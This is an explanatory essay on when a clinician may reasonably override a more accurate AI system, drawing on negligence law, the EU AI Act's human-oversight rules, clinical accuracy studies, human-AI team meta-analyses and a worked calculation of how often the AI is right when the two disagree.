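# When declining to defer to a more capable AI becomes unreasonable

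## Deference, override and the standard of reasonable conduct

AI systems now outperform the experts they advise on a growing number of tasks, including reading some medical images. The expert usually still makes the final decision. If she rejects the system's answer and somebody comes to harm, a court, an employer or a professional body may ask her why. Judging whether her refusal was reasonable requires some law, statistics and psychology. It also bears on the larger problem of how people can keep a working check on machines that are usually right.

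Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a case that researchers at Penn State, Brown University and Seton Hall University invented for an experiment with mock jurors. Software flags a patient's head CT scan as abnormal, but a radiologist looks at the scan and reports no sign of bleeding. There is a bleed, nobody treats it, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage and sues.

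### Deferring and overriding

To defer to an AI is to act on its output because it is the AI's output, even when one's own judgment differs. The radiologist defers if she looks again at the flagged scan, still sees no bleed, and acts on the flag anyway. If she now sees the bleed, the flag has helped her, but she has not deferred. An override is a decision to act against the AI's output in a particular case, as the radiologist did when she reported a clear scan. A veto is the standing power behind such decisions, which allows someone to stop or reverse what an AI recommends or does, whether or not they ever use it.

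Philosophers disagree about how completely people should defer to AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes a view he calls AI preemptionism, which holds that the output of a reliably superior system should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The argument for it is that if a source has consistently been more accurate than you, adjusting its answer with your own evidence will, on the whole, make the answer worse. Lange objects that even a superior system may lack some of the facts the user has, and that an opaque system shows no hesitation or reasoning that would let the user notice this. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with such a system's verdict is given no other reasons for it.

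Lange's alternative treats the output as one weighty reason among the others. The user defers by default and holds back under any of four conditions. In the brain-scan case they might look like this:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI. The patient is a child, say, and the developer tested the software on adults.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error, such as a habit of mistaking calcium deposits for blood.
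- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. An older scan, which the software never received, shows the same bright spot.

The radiologist's impression alone that the scan is clear is not on this list. It would count under the third condition only if she were about as reliable as the software, and the problem arises because she is not. Most defensible overrides will therefore have to rest on the fourth condition, which is hard to apply because a user who cannot see what the system considered can only guess at what it left out. Lange is also writing about what to believe, whereas a doctor has to decide what to do. The doctor may reasonably believe that a scan is clear and still order another one, because missing a bleed does much more harm than an unnecessary scan.

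### Oversight and automation bias

A veto is one part of human oversight, in which people watch an AI system, understand its limits and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that oversight must be deliberate, with named people in assigned roles, and that it is effective only if it makes harms rarer and milder. They use a very similar example, software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. They class the radiologist who reads the flagged scan as a user of the tool, while the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and safety officers who watch for drift, a gradual change in the software's performance. Their framework also includes real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient. A hospital can therefore let radiologists override the software at the workstation and still lack the other layers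 of oversight. Gaube and her co-authors warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseer must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", in the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how to enforce this duty, stresses that the Act requires a human who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present, and that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. The duty does not bind anyone yet. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the high-risk rules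 apply to uses such as employment and border control from 2 December 2027, and makers of medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe two forms that researchers have found in settings such as aviation. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its bad advice. The first form reverses the brain-scan case. The software passes a scan that contains a bleed, and the radiologist, reassured, passes it too. Automation bias and sound deference can look identical from the outside, since both end in agreement with the machine. They differ in whether the person had good grounds for relying on the output and would have noticed a reason not to. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers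 to be aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this too narrow, because the bias also stems from the system's design and the context in which people use it.

### Reasonable conduct and correct answers

In negligence, the branch of civil law that deals with careless harm, the radiologist is not at fault merely because the software was right, the radiologist was wrong and the patient was injured. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that English law holds a person liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, and that a wrong choice may still have been reasonable. The law judges conduct against the standard of care, which is what it expects of a reasonably competent person in the same role and situation, in this case an ordinarily skilled radiologist. Even ordinarily skilled radiologists miss bleeds, so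 a miss is negligent when the conduct that led to it fell below what such a radiologist would have done with the same scan and the same information.

The flag is part of that information. On the day of the scan, nobody knew that it was correct. The radiologist knew what she could see herself and, at best, how often such flags are correct and for which patients. If the software raises nine false alarms for every real bleed, she should look at the image again after a flag, but she has little reason to distrust a careful second look. If the software is almost never wrong, signing off after a quick glance looks careless, even if the scan turns out to be clear.

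Berz points out that lawyers use "standard of care" in two senses: the benchmark of a reasonably competent person, which stays fixed, and what that person would do, which changes as tools and expectations change. For example, a radiologist who can treat a software warning as optional this year may be required by ordinary competence to consider it a few years from now.

Scholars dispute how much of that change superior accuracy can bring about by itself. In 2019 A. Michael Froomkin and co-authors predicted in the *Arizona Law Review* that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require its use in certain sectors of diagnostics. Berz, who quotes them, responds that reasonableness cannot be reduced to statistical superiority, because it depends on what a human decision-maker could grasp and act on in the circumstances. The two positions conflict,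 but less than they seem to, since a doctor can use a machine without following its recommendation.

### Using the AI, following it and keeping a veto

Arguments about "deferring to AI" often run three separate questions together.

Hospitals and professional bodies can largely decide in advance whether an expert must use the AI at all. According to Berz, doctors have a duty to use a tool only if it has good statistics, regulators have approved it, a body with authority over clinical practice has endorsed it, and doctors know enough about its scope and limits. Once these conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the tool owes an explanation, and unease alone is not an adequate one.

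A doctor's duty to run the software does not settle whether she must follow its answer about a particular patient. Berz argues that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor, and that its general advantage may not have been decisive for this patient. This is true, but it weakens the case for deference less than it first appears to. Hardly any doctor has figures comparing her own error rate with the software's, and without them the average doctor's performance is the best available guess about hers. The result therefore depends heavily on who must supply the comparison. Berz places that burden on the person who alleges negligence, and concludes that such a person can rarely meet it. An employer or a professional body that put the burden on the doctor would reach the opposite result from the same facts.

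Whether people should keep the power to override the AI is a question about the design of institutions, and it can't be answered from a single scan. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans", and grounds it in an ethical commitment to keep authority and accountability with the clinician. Lange offers a reason that does not depend on ethics, namely that default deference is safe only if someone is in a position to notice when the conditions for it fail.

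The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A hospital may require its radiologists to run the software, leave them free to reject its flags, and still discipline one who rejects a flag without looking at the image again. A veto may be worth keeping even if most overrides make matters worse, provided the rest catch something bad enough, such as a faulty update that makes the software miss every small bleed for a week. But the reasons for keeping a veto do not justify any particular use of it. Neither the principle that humans must stay in control nor the software's better average settles whether the radiologist's reading was reasonable.

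### Why accuracy strains the human check

As an AI becomes more accurate, deferring to it makes more sense, but its accuracy also makes human checks harder to perform and justify.

Research on automation has long dealt with the difficulty of human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this theme to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which operators' skill and awareness fade as the automated system becomes more capable, leaving them least ready to step in when it matters most. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a hypothetical radiologist who, after the hundredth scan with a very accurate tool, has drifted from evaluating the image to confirming the tool's reading. Some measurements also suggest a loss of skill, usually called deskilling. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study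 in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced, though they treat this research as young and in need of confirmation.

Overriding an AI gets harder to justify as it improves, partly because the person overriding it is more likely to be wrong. When a radiologist and a program disagree about whether a scan shows a bleed, exactly one of them is wrong, and if the program improves while the radiologist does not, it is increasingly the radiologist. Hindsight also makes overriding harder to justify. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown, told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing an abnormality which AI correctly found could leave a radiologist worse off legally than missing it with no AI involved. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane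 and colleagues, 2026), experiments in the United States suggest that lay jurors think this way. Bernstein's colleague Grayson Baird told Penn State that radiologists now have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and leads to follow-up scans and tests.

These pressures probably reinforce each other. A radiologist who expects blame for overriding will override less, practise independent reading less, and have weaker grounds the next time she disagrees. Deference can still be right, because if the software is better, more deference means fewer missed bleeds for as long as the software stays good. The harm comes when the software fails in a way nobody foresaw and the radiologist can no longer tell.

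### Who faces the question

Clinicians may have only minutes to decide whether to defer to an AI, while courts judge that decision years later, knowing how things turned out. Hospitals and other employers decide which tools to buy and whether a doctor sees the image before or after the AI's opinion. Regulators have to define what counts as a real human check on an AI's decision. The World Economic Forum notes that, under European data protection law, human review of an automated decision counts only if the reviewer has the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

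AI developers face a version of the problem when they build agents, which are systems that carry out long chains of actions with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes. It recommends human decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Mitchell and colleagues report that users who must approve request after request stop paying close attention. Fewer and better-chosen approvals therefore make sense. But loosening the requirements as an agent's record improves also puts people in the radiologist's position, because they get less practice at judging the system.

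Most of the evidence comes from medicine, particularly radiology. AI has gone further into radiology than into other areas of medicine, which is why the brain-scan case is set there. Scans are also well suited to study because the question is narrow and later events often reveal the right answer. Court judgments are scarce because most malpractice claims settle out of court and off the public record, and the rest take years. For now, much of what is known about how a jury would treat the radiologist comes from studies with invented patients and mock jurors.

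## Establishing that an AI outperforms the experts it advises

Before anyone can hold the radiologist's override against her, they need evidence that the software reads such scans better than she does. Few studies measure exactly that. Someone who has to judge an override will meet evidence on three different comparisons and needs to keep them apart:

- the AI against the average expert
- the AI against this particular expert
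- the AI working alone against an expert who uses it and has the last word.

Suppose the software finds 90 of every 100 bleeds and the hospital's radiologists find 85 on average. The radiologist who overrode it may find 94. Radiologists working with the software may find 96, because each catches bleeds that the other misses, or only 87, because the radiologists dismiss some of its correct flags. The software's lead over the average doesn't rule out any of these results.

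Hospitals deciding whether to buy a tool usually want to know how experts perform with and without it. If experts do better with the tool, that shows it helps, but not whether they would have done even better by deferring to it more often.

### The AI against the average expert

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models, language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, against doctors in six experiments. One experiment used the records of 76 random patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers gave o1 and two senior physicians the text of each record as it stood at three moments: triage on arrival, the first assessment by a doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and the doctors each listed likely diagnoses, and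 two other senior physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or an AI, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

At triage, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 of the 76 patients (67%), while the two doctors did so for 42 and 38. By admission, when the record contained far more information, o1 did so for 62 patients and the doctors for 60 and 53. Its lead over the better doctor had shrunk from nine patients to two, and the differences were statistically significant only at the two earlier stages. The scoring was also fairly rough, since the two scorers agreed on only 54% of their ratings.

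The other five experiments used written cases, and their results were more mixed than the headline result. On five cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview, an early version of the model, had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors with ordinary reference materials. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% against the doctors' 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not quite statistically significant. The model did not do significantly better than the doctors on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, such as a brain bleed, which are so dangerous that a doctor must consider them even when they are unlikely.

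*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response letter by allenlimd, disputes that the 55-point gap on the management cases can be attributed cleanly to a better model. It also quotes Hopkins and Cornelisse, who wrote in the commentary accompanying the study that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". The researchers have softened their own language somewhat. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), credited the model with "superhuman" abilities, but the published title and abstract do not use the word.

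The model and the doctors both worked from text alone, without seeing scans or the patient. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors mostly have to decide where a patient should go and what to do immediately, and that naming the disease is often secondary. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the models are very good at integrating information a physician has already gathered, but "not at all good" at the other parts of diagnosis. He thinks their most obvious use is as a second check that catches a doctor heading in the wrong direction.

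Such tests have another weakness: they usually present the whole case at once. Microsoft researchers tried to fix this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) by turning 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The human or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model has the case file, answers questions and returns test results, inventing plausible ones where the published case has none. The exercise also tracks the cost of every visit and test.

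Microsoft's "orchestrator" makes one language model act as a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work for quality. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, it reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases at roughly $2,400 per case. Twenty-one American and British doctors, who worked on only the 56 most recent cases, averaged 19.9% at $2,963 per case, and the best of them got 41%.

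The fourfold lead is not decisive, because the doctors were tested at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the journal had chosen the cases because they were hard and instructive. The researchers barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online sources, partly because the answers are on the internet. In practice, a generalist with a baffling patient looks things up, asks a colleague or refers the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team. They also point out that none of their patients was healthy, so they could not measure how often the system finds disease that isn't there. The same gap would be serious in evidence about software that reads mostly normal scans.

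A supplement to the Nature Medicine comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) tabulates eight other recent studies, and the AI came out ahead in all of them. In one, Liévin and colleagues (2026) had actors play patients over several visits. The AI's first-visit plans met specialists' standards of appropriate care 95% of the time, compared with 72% for those of 21 primary care doctors, but the doctors had to consult through a text chat they were not used to. In another, Ferber and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on old emergency cases in a simulated record system. It diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians, though a program had generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries.

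In a study described in the same supplement, researchers used a benchmark called NOHARM to test 31 language models on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The models' recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Their safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on tests of medical knowledge, so a model can rank high on diagnosis and still give advice that a careful doctor ought to reject.

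Current models are considerably more capable than any in these studies, so the accuracy figures probably understate what an AI could now do on the same cases. Testing a better model would not fix the gaps, however, because they lie in the design of the studies. For example, a test without healthy patients cannot measure how often a model raises false alarms.

#### Results from working clinics

There is less evidence from real clinical use, and it is less favourable to AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Bilal Mateen and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, it was one of the first trials to test whether generative AI improves results for patients. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, the health workers who see patients at these clinics,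 to work with or without a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checked their notes as they typed and flagged possible errors, and the officers decided which suggestions to adopt.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favored the AI group, whose odds of failure were 23% lower, but the margin of error ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Mateen and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

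The clinicians' work improved with the AI, but on average their patients' outcomes did not. The medical reference service epocrates reports that blinded reviewers found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group, and judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, and all of those surveyed said that it improved their care. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) about a child with a serious condition whom she would have sent home on any other day. Such cases can occur without changing the average outcome, since treatment seldom failed in either group, two weeks is a short time, and many of the errors that the tool prevented may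 not have mattered to the patient.

The trial tested only whether the AI's advice helped the clinical officers and did not compare its performance with theirs. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also notes that ordinary care is already better in richer countries, so the results may not carry over there.

One study at a virtual urgent care service compared an AI's recommendations with those of doctors treating real patients. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists the study's weaknesses. The patients had simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. This matters for deference because a system that declines the hard cases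 has shown its superiority only on the rest.

### The AI against this expert

Experts vary widely in performance. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had 140 radiologists look for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Without AI, the share of true abnormalities that a radiologist detected ranged from 20.0% to 92.7%. Some of that spread may come from how readily each radiologist reports a doubtful finding, since the share of normal images they correctly cleared also varied, from 81.5% to 99.2%. Even so, a program that found 75% of abnormalities would find many more than some of these radiologists and fewer than others.

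An AI that easily beats the average person will still lose to a few people. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pooled the answers of five language models to more than 2,000 written cases and compared the pool with physicians who had answered the same cases online. The pool beat 85% of the physicians, tied with another 8% and did worse than about 7%. It would be rash to conclude that this 7% need not defer, because many had answered only one or a few cases and may have been lucky.

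Luck is the main obstacle to this comparison. A radiologist who does badly on one batch of scans has probably been partly unlucky, so she will tend to do better on the next batch even if nothing changes. When Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill and the benefit from AI on the same cases, the weaker radiologists appeared to gain most from the AI, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each measurement. A hospital that wants to show that a particular doctor should rely more on the software needs many of her cases, and it must use different ones to identify her as weak and to show that the AI would have helped.

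The benefit of AI help also varied between radiologists. On a 100-point scale of error, individual results ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, they ranged from an improvement of 5.6 points to a worsening of 8.9. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who benefited. Inaccurate AI predictions, however, made radiologists less accurate.

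Smaller studies don't resolve the matter. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years' experience improved significantly with AI help, while a colleague with 15 years' experience, who had been more accurate without it, did not. That may be a ceiling effect, but the sample was only two radiologists. A 2026 review, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that junior clinicians using AI were still less accurate than senior clinicians using it. Seniority may therefore affect the accuracy of the final answer, but it is a poor guide to who should rely on the software.

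#### Particular patients

The average can also hide differences between patients, and most of the headline comparisons do not establish whether the AI's lead holds for every group. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) mentions recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI at diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, and cases with atypical features. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review of three-dimensional breast imaging, found different results in European and North American studies, so a hospital on one continent should be careful with figures from the other. Zöller and colleagues cite evidence that language models repeat discredited ideas about race and medicine, and say their own study was not designed to detect such unfairness.

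Patients who are getting worse pose a special problem because the right answer changes over time. The benchmark SCT-Bench tests for this by describing a case, adding a new and possibly conflicting fact, and asking how that fact changes the likely diagnosis or treatment. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a system that has mastered multiple-choice medical questions may still do poorly on it. Most of the studies above would not reveal that weakness, since a written case usually gives the model an account that someone has already organized.

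Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant, gives a bedside example in Daily Briefing's *AI and physicians* (2026). More than once in a neurological intensive care unit, she acted because something seemed wrong to her, even though the imaging and coma scores indicated that the patient was unchanged. She believes that deferring to the data would have changed the outcome each time. This is weak evidence, because she does not count the occasions when her instinct was wrong, but it shows what a sound reason for overriding might look like. If she was reacting to something visible in the patient that never reached the chart, she had information that no system reading the chart could have weighed, which is the fourth of Lange's conditions for holding back.

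### The AI alone against an expert who uses it

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests the common assumption that an expert with an AI must do at least as well as either of them alone. It pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper puts these on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

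On average, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination still beat the unaided people but did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. They propose that people who are worse than the AI lack that sense, and more often replace a right answer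 with a wrong one when they overrule it.

The meta-analysis is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, since all the experiments predate the reasoning models. It covers decisions of many kinds, with students and online workers among the participants, though at least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. The finding about who is better alone has held up rather well, though. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics also describes, found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. In the earlier research on matching faces that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews, people with AI help never surpassed the AI's own accuracy. Three of the medical studies in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* measured doctors, doctors with AI and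 AI alone on the same task:

| Study | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Managing patients, five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 hard cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

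The doctors never beat the AI, but how far they trailed it varied a great deal. Doctors using GPT-4 did almost as well as GPT-4 alone on the management cases, but using it hardly improved their performance on the diagnostic cases.

#### Two reasons for doubt

The design of these experiments may explain part of the loss. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one sitting, without practicing first or learning whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than whichever was better alone (g = 0.12), and in the others they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure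 clearly differs from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

Berger and colleagues call this correlational because none of the experiments gave feedback to only some participants in order to compare them with the rest. If they are right, useful feedback will still be hard to provide in medicine. They note that feedback teaches people little when it is noisy or late, and a radiologist may learn weeks later, or never, whether a scan she passed contained a bleed.

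The other reason for doubt comes from the study by Zöller and colleagues, in which mixed groups of physicians and language models produced the most accurate diagnoses. The study combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians on 2,133 written cases with lists of the five most likely diagnoses from each of five models. It scored every diagnosis by its place on each list, gave more weight to the more accurate sources and added up the scores. Adding even one physician to any of the models made the diagnoses more accurate, although most of the models were better than the average physician.

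Combining diagnoses from physicians and models works because they make different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it in 30% to 38% of cases, and a group of five physicians had included it in 55% to 65%. When the physicians and the models were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, so the correct diagnosis tended to rank highest in the combined list.

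The two findings are compatible. In the physician study, a formula combined the answers, so no physician saw a model's answer or could reject it. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, by contrast, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. A less accurate expert can evidently still have useful information, and people can waste it when they decide for themselves whose answer to use. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because it was smallest for the best model, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

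### The argument for taking the doctor out

The boldest conclusion from this research appears in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, reject the common view that doctors assisted by AI will provide the best care. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skill. Once AI is consistently better alone, they say, doctors who correct it are likely to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" such tasks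 by 2030.

Medical Economics gives the fullest account of their evidence. It includes Microsoft's orchestrator, the Vaccaro meta-analysis and a Google system that physicians rated above other physicians in 159 simulated consultations. It also includes a randomised trial with real patients, in which people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, against more than 56 days with ordinary care. To explain why doctors would spoil good advice, they point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. They report that about three-quarters of studies of algorithm aversion find it, and that highly trained experts show it most strongly. They also compare medicine to chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers.

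The chess comparison favors the AI because both players see the whole board, whereas a doctor may know things about a patient that nobody has entered in the record. The larger difficulty is that the conclusion doesn't follow directly from the experiments, which show that giving a less accurate person the final word tends to lower accuracy. A hospital could respond by removing the person, but it could also change how it combines the two opinions, as Zöller and colleagues did, or divide the work so that each side does only what it does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found three experiments that had divided the work in advance. On average, those combinations beat both the person and the AI, but with so few results the gain could be due to chance.

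Two of the essay's authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. Prasad, a physician who finds the essay's central claim plausible, responds that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would welcome a rebuttal alongside each one by someone without conflicts. The financial interests are a reason to check how the essay selected its studies, but not to doubt the meta-analysis, which other people carried out.

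The authors also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that language models still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that nobody knows how often doctors misdiagnose patients in ordinary practice, only that the rate is high. Without that figure, any claim about how far an AI outperforms doctors in real clinics is partly guesswork.

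#### The replies

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US doctors, published a framework for the physician's role in the same week. It lists five lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians "have to be in the loop", and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine.

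The essay's claim concerns diagnosis and similar tasks, so the fact that medicine involves more than diagnosis hardly weakens it. A doctor can be indispensable for explaining a brain bleed to a family and still be the wrong person to overrule the software about whether there is one. The AMA also has an interest in the answer, because it represents the doctors whose work is in question.

Sumant Ranji, a physician, makes a more damaging objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Most of the studies behind the essay measure what clinicians do, such as taking a history or naming a disease, rather than what happens to their patients. Ranji draws on the long effort to measure the quality of health care, in which hospitals have repeatedly improved on the first kind of measure and found that patients were no better off. He cites the Kenyan trial, where clinicians' work improved but the outcome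 for patients did not, and asks for real-world comparisons of patients' outcomes and experience before anyone replaces clinicians.

Emanuel and his co-authors could reply that the Kenyan trial tested exactly the arrangement they criticise, in which clinicians are free to ignore the AI. They predict disappointing results from that arrangement, so the trial hardly refutes them. But it does not support them either, since it had no group in which the AI acted alone. The demand for evidence on patient outcomes also applies to both sides, and the trials above do not prove that patients do better when a doctor can overrule a more accurate system. The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted by Southwick, said the essay's claim "remains unproven", and the same is true of the AMA's position.

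### What evidence of superiority must show

An accuracy figure from a published study can start an inquiry into whether someone should have deferred. Before it counts against anyone, a court, employer or professional body should be able to answer most of these questions:

- Did the study test this version of the software on this task? Results for a model that hospitals no longer use, or for diagnosis when the dispute is about treatment, are only indirect evidence.
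- Did it include patients like this one, in a similar setting, and healthy people as well as sick ones? How many cases did the AI decline to answer?
- Were the human competitors the right specialists, with the images, colleagues and reference works that they normally have?
- Who decided what the correct answer was? Judges should not know whose answer they are scoring, and ideally they should have more to go on than the written record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used physicians on site and laboratory tests to assess care plans at two Nigerian clinics.
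- Did the AI make fewer dangerous errors, or only fewer errors?
- If the complaint is against one expert, is there a record of her own accuracy on enough comparable cases? Without one, the average is only a guess about her.
- If the proposal is to take away her power to override, has anyone compared the AI alone with experts who use it in the actual workflow, after they have had time to learn its weaknesses?
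- Did patients do better?

Hardly any system can yet satisfy the whole list, but not every decision requires that. A hospital can reasonably tell its radiologists to look again at a flagged scan based on good accuracy figures alone, because a second look takes little time. Disciplining a radiologist who looked again and still disagreed would require evidence about her and about patients like hers.

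## Calculating when to override a more accurate system

Suppose a hospital has shown that its software reads head scans better than its radiologists do. A radiologist who disagrees with the software is more likely to be wrong than right. To decide whether to override it, she needs to know how much more likely, whether she has information the software lacks, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

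### How often the AI is right in a disagreement

Suppose an AI answers a set of yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and a person answers them with 80% accuracy. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the person. Both are right in 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 2% (0.1 × 0.2). They disagree in the remaining 26%, with the AI right in 18% of all cases and the person in 8%. The AI is therefore right in 69% of disagreements (0.18 / 0.26). A person who knows nothing else should go with the AI, although they will give up the right answer in almost a third of disagreements.

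Assuming that their errors are independent is optimistic, because a blurred image or a very small bleed is hard for everyone. Suppose the person and the AI are wrong together in 8% of cases instead of 2%, with the same accuracy as before. The AI is then wrong alone in only 2% of cases and the person in 12%, so the AI is right in 86% of disagreements (0.12 / 0.14). When they agree, their answer is right 91% of the time, down from 97% with independent errors and hardly better than the AI's answer by itself.

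A hospital can't calculate this overlap from the two accuracy figures alone. It has to count how often its radiologists are right when the software is wrong, which is 80% of the time in the first example and 20% in the second. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, the comparable figure for individual physicians was 30% to 38%.

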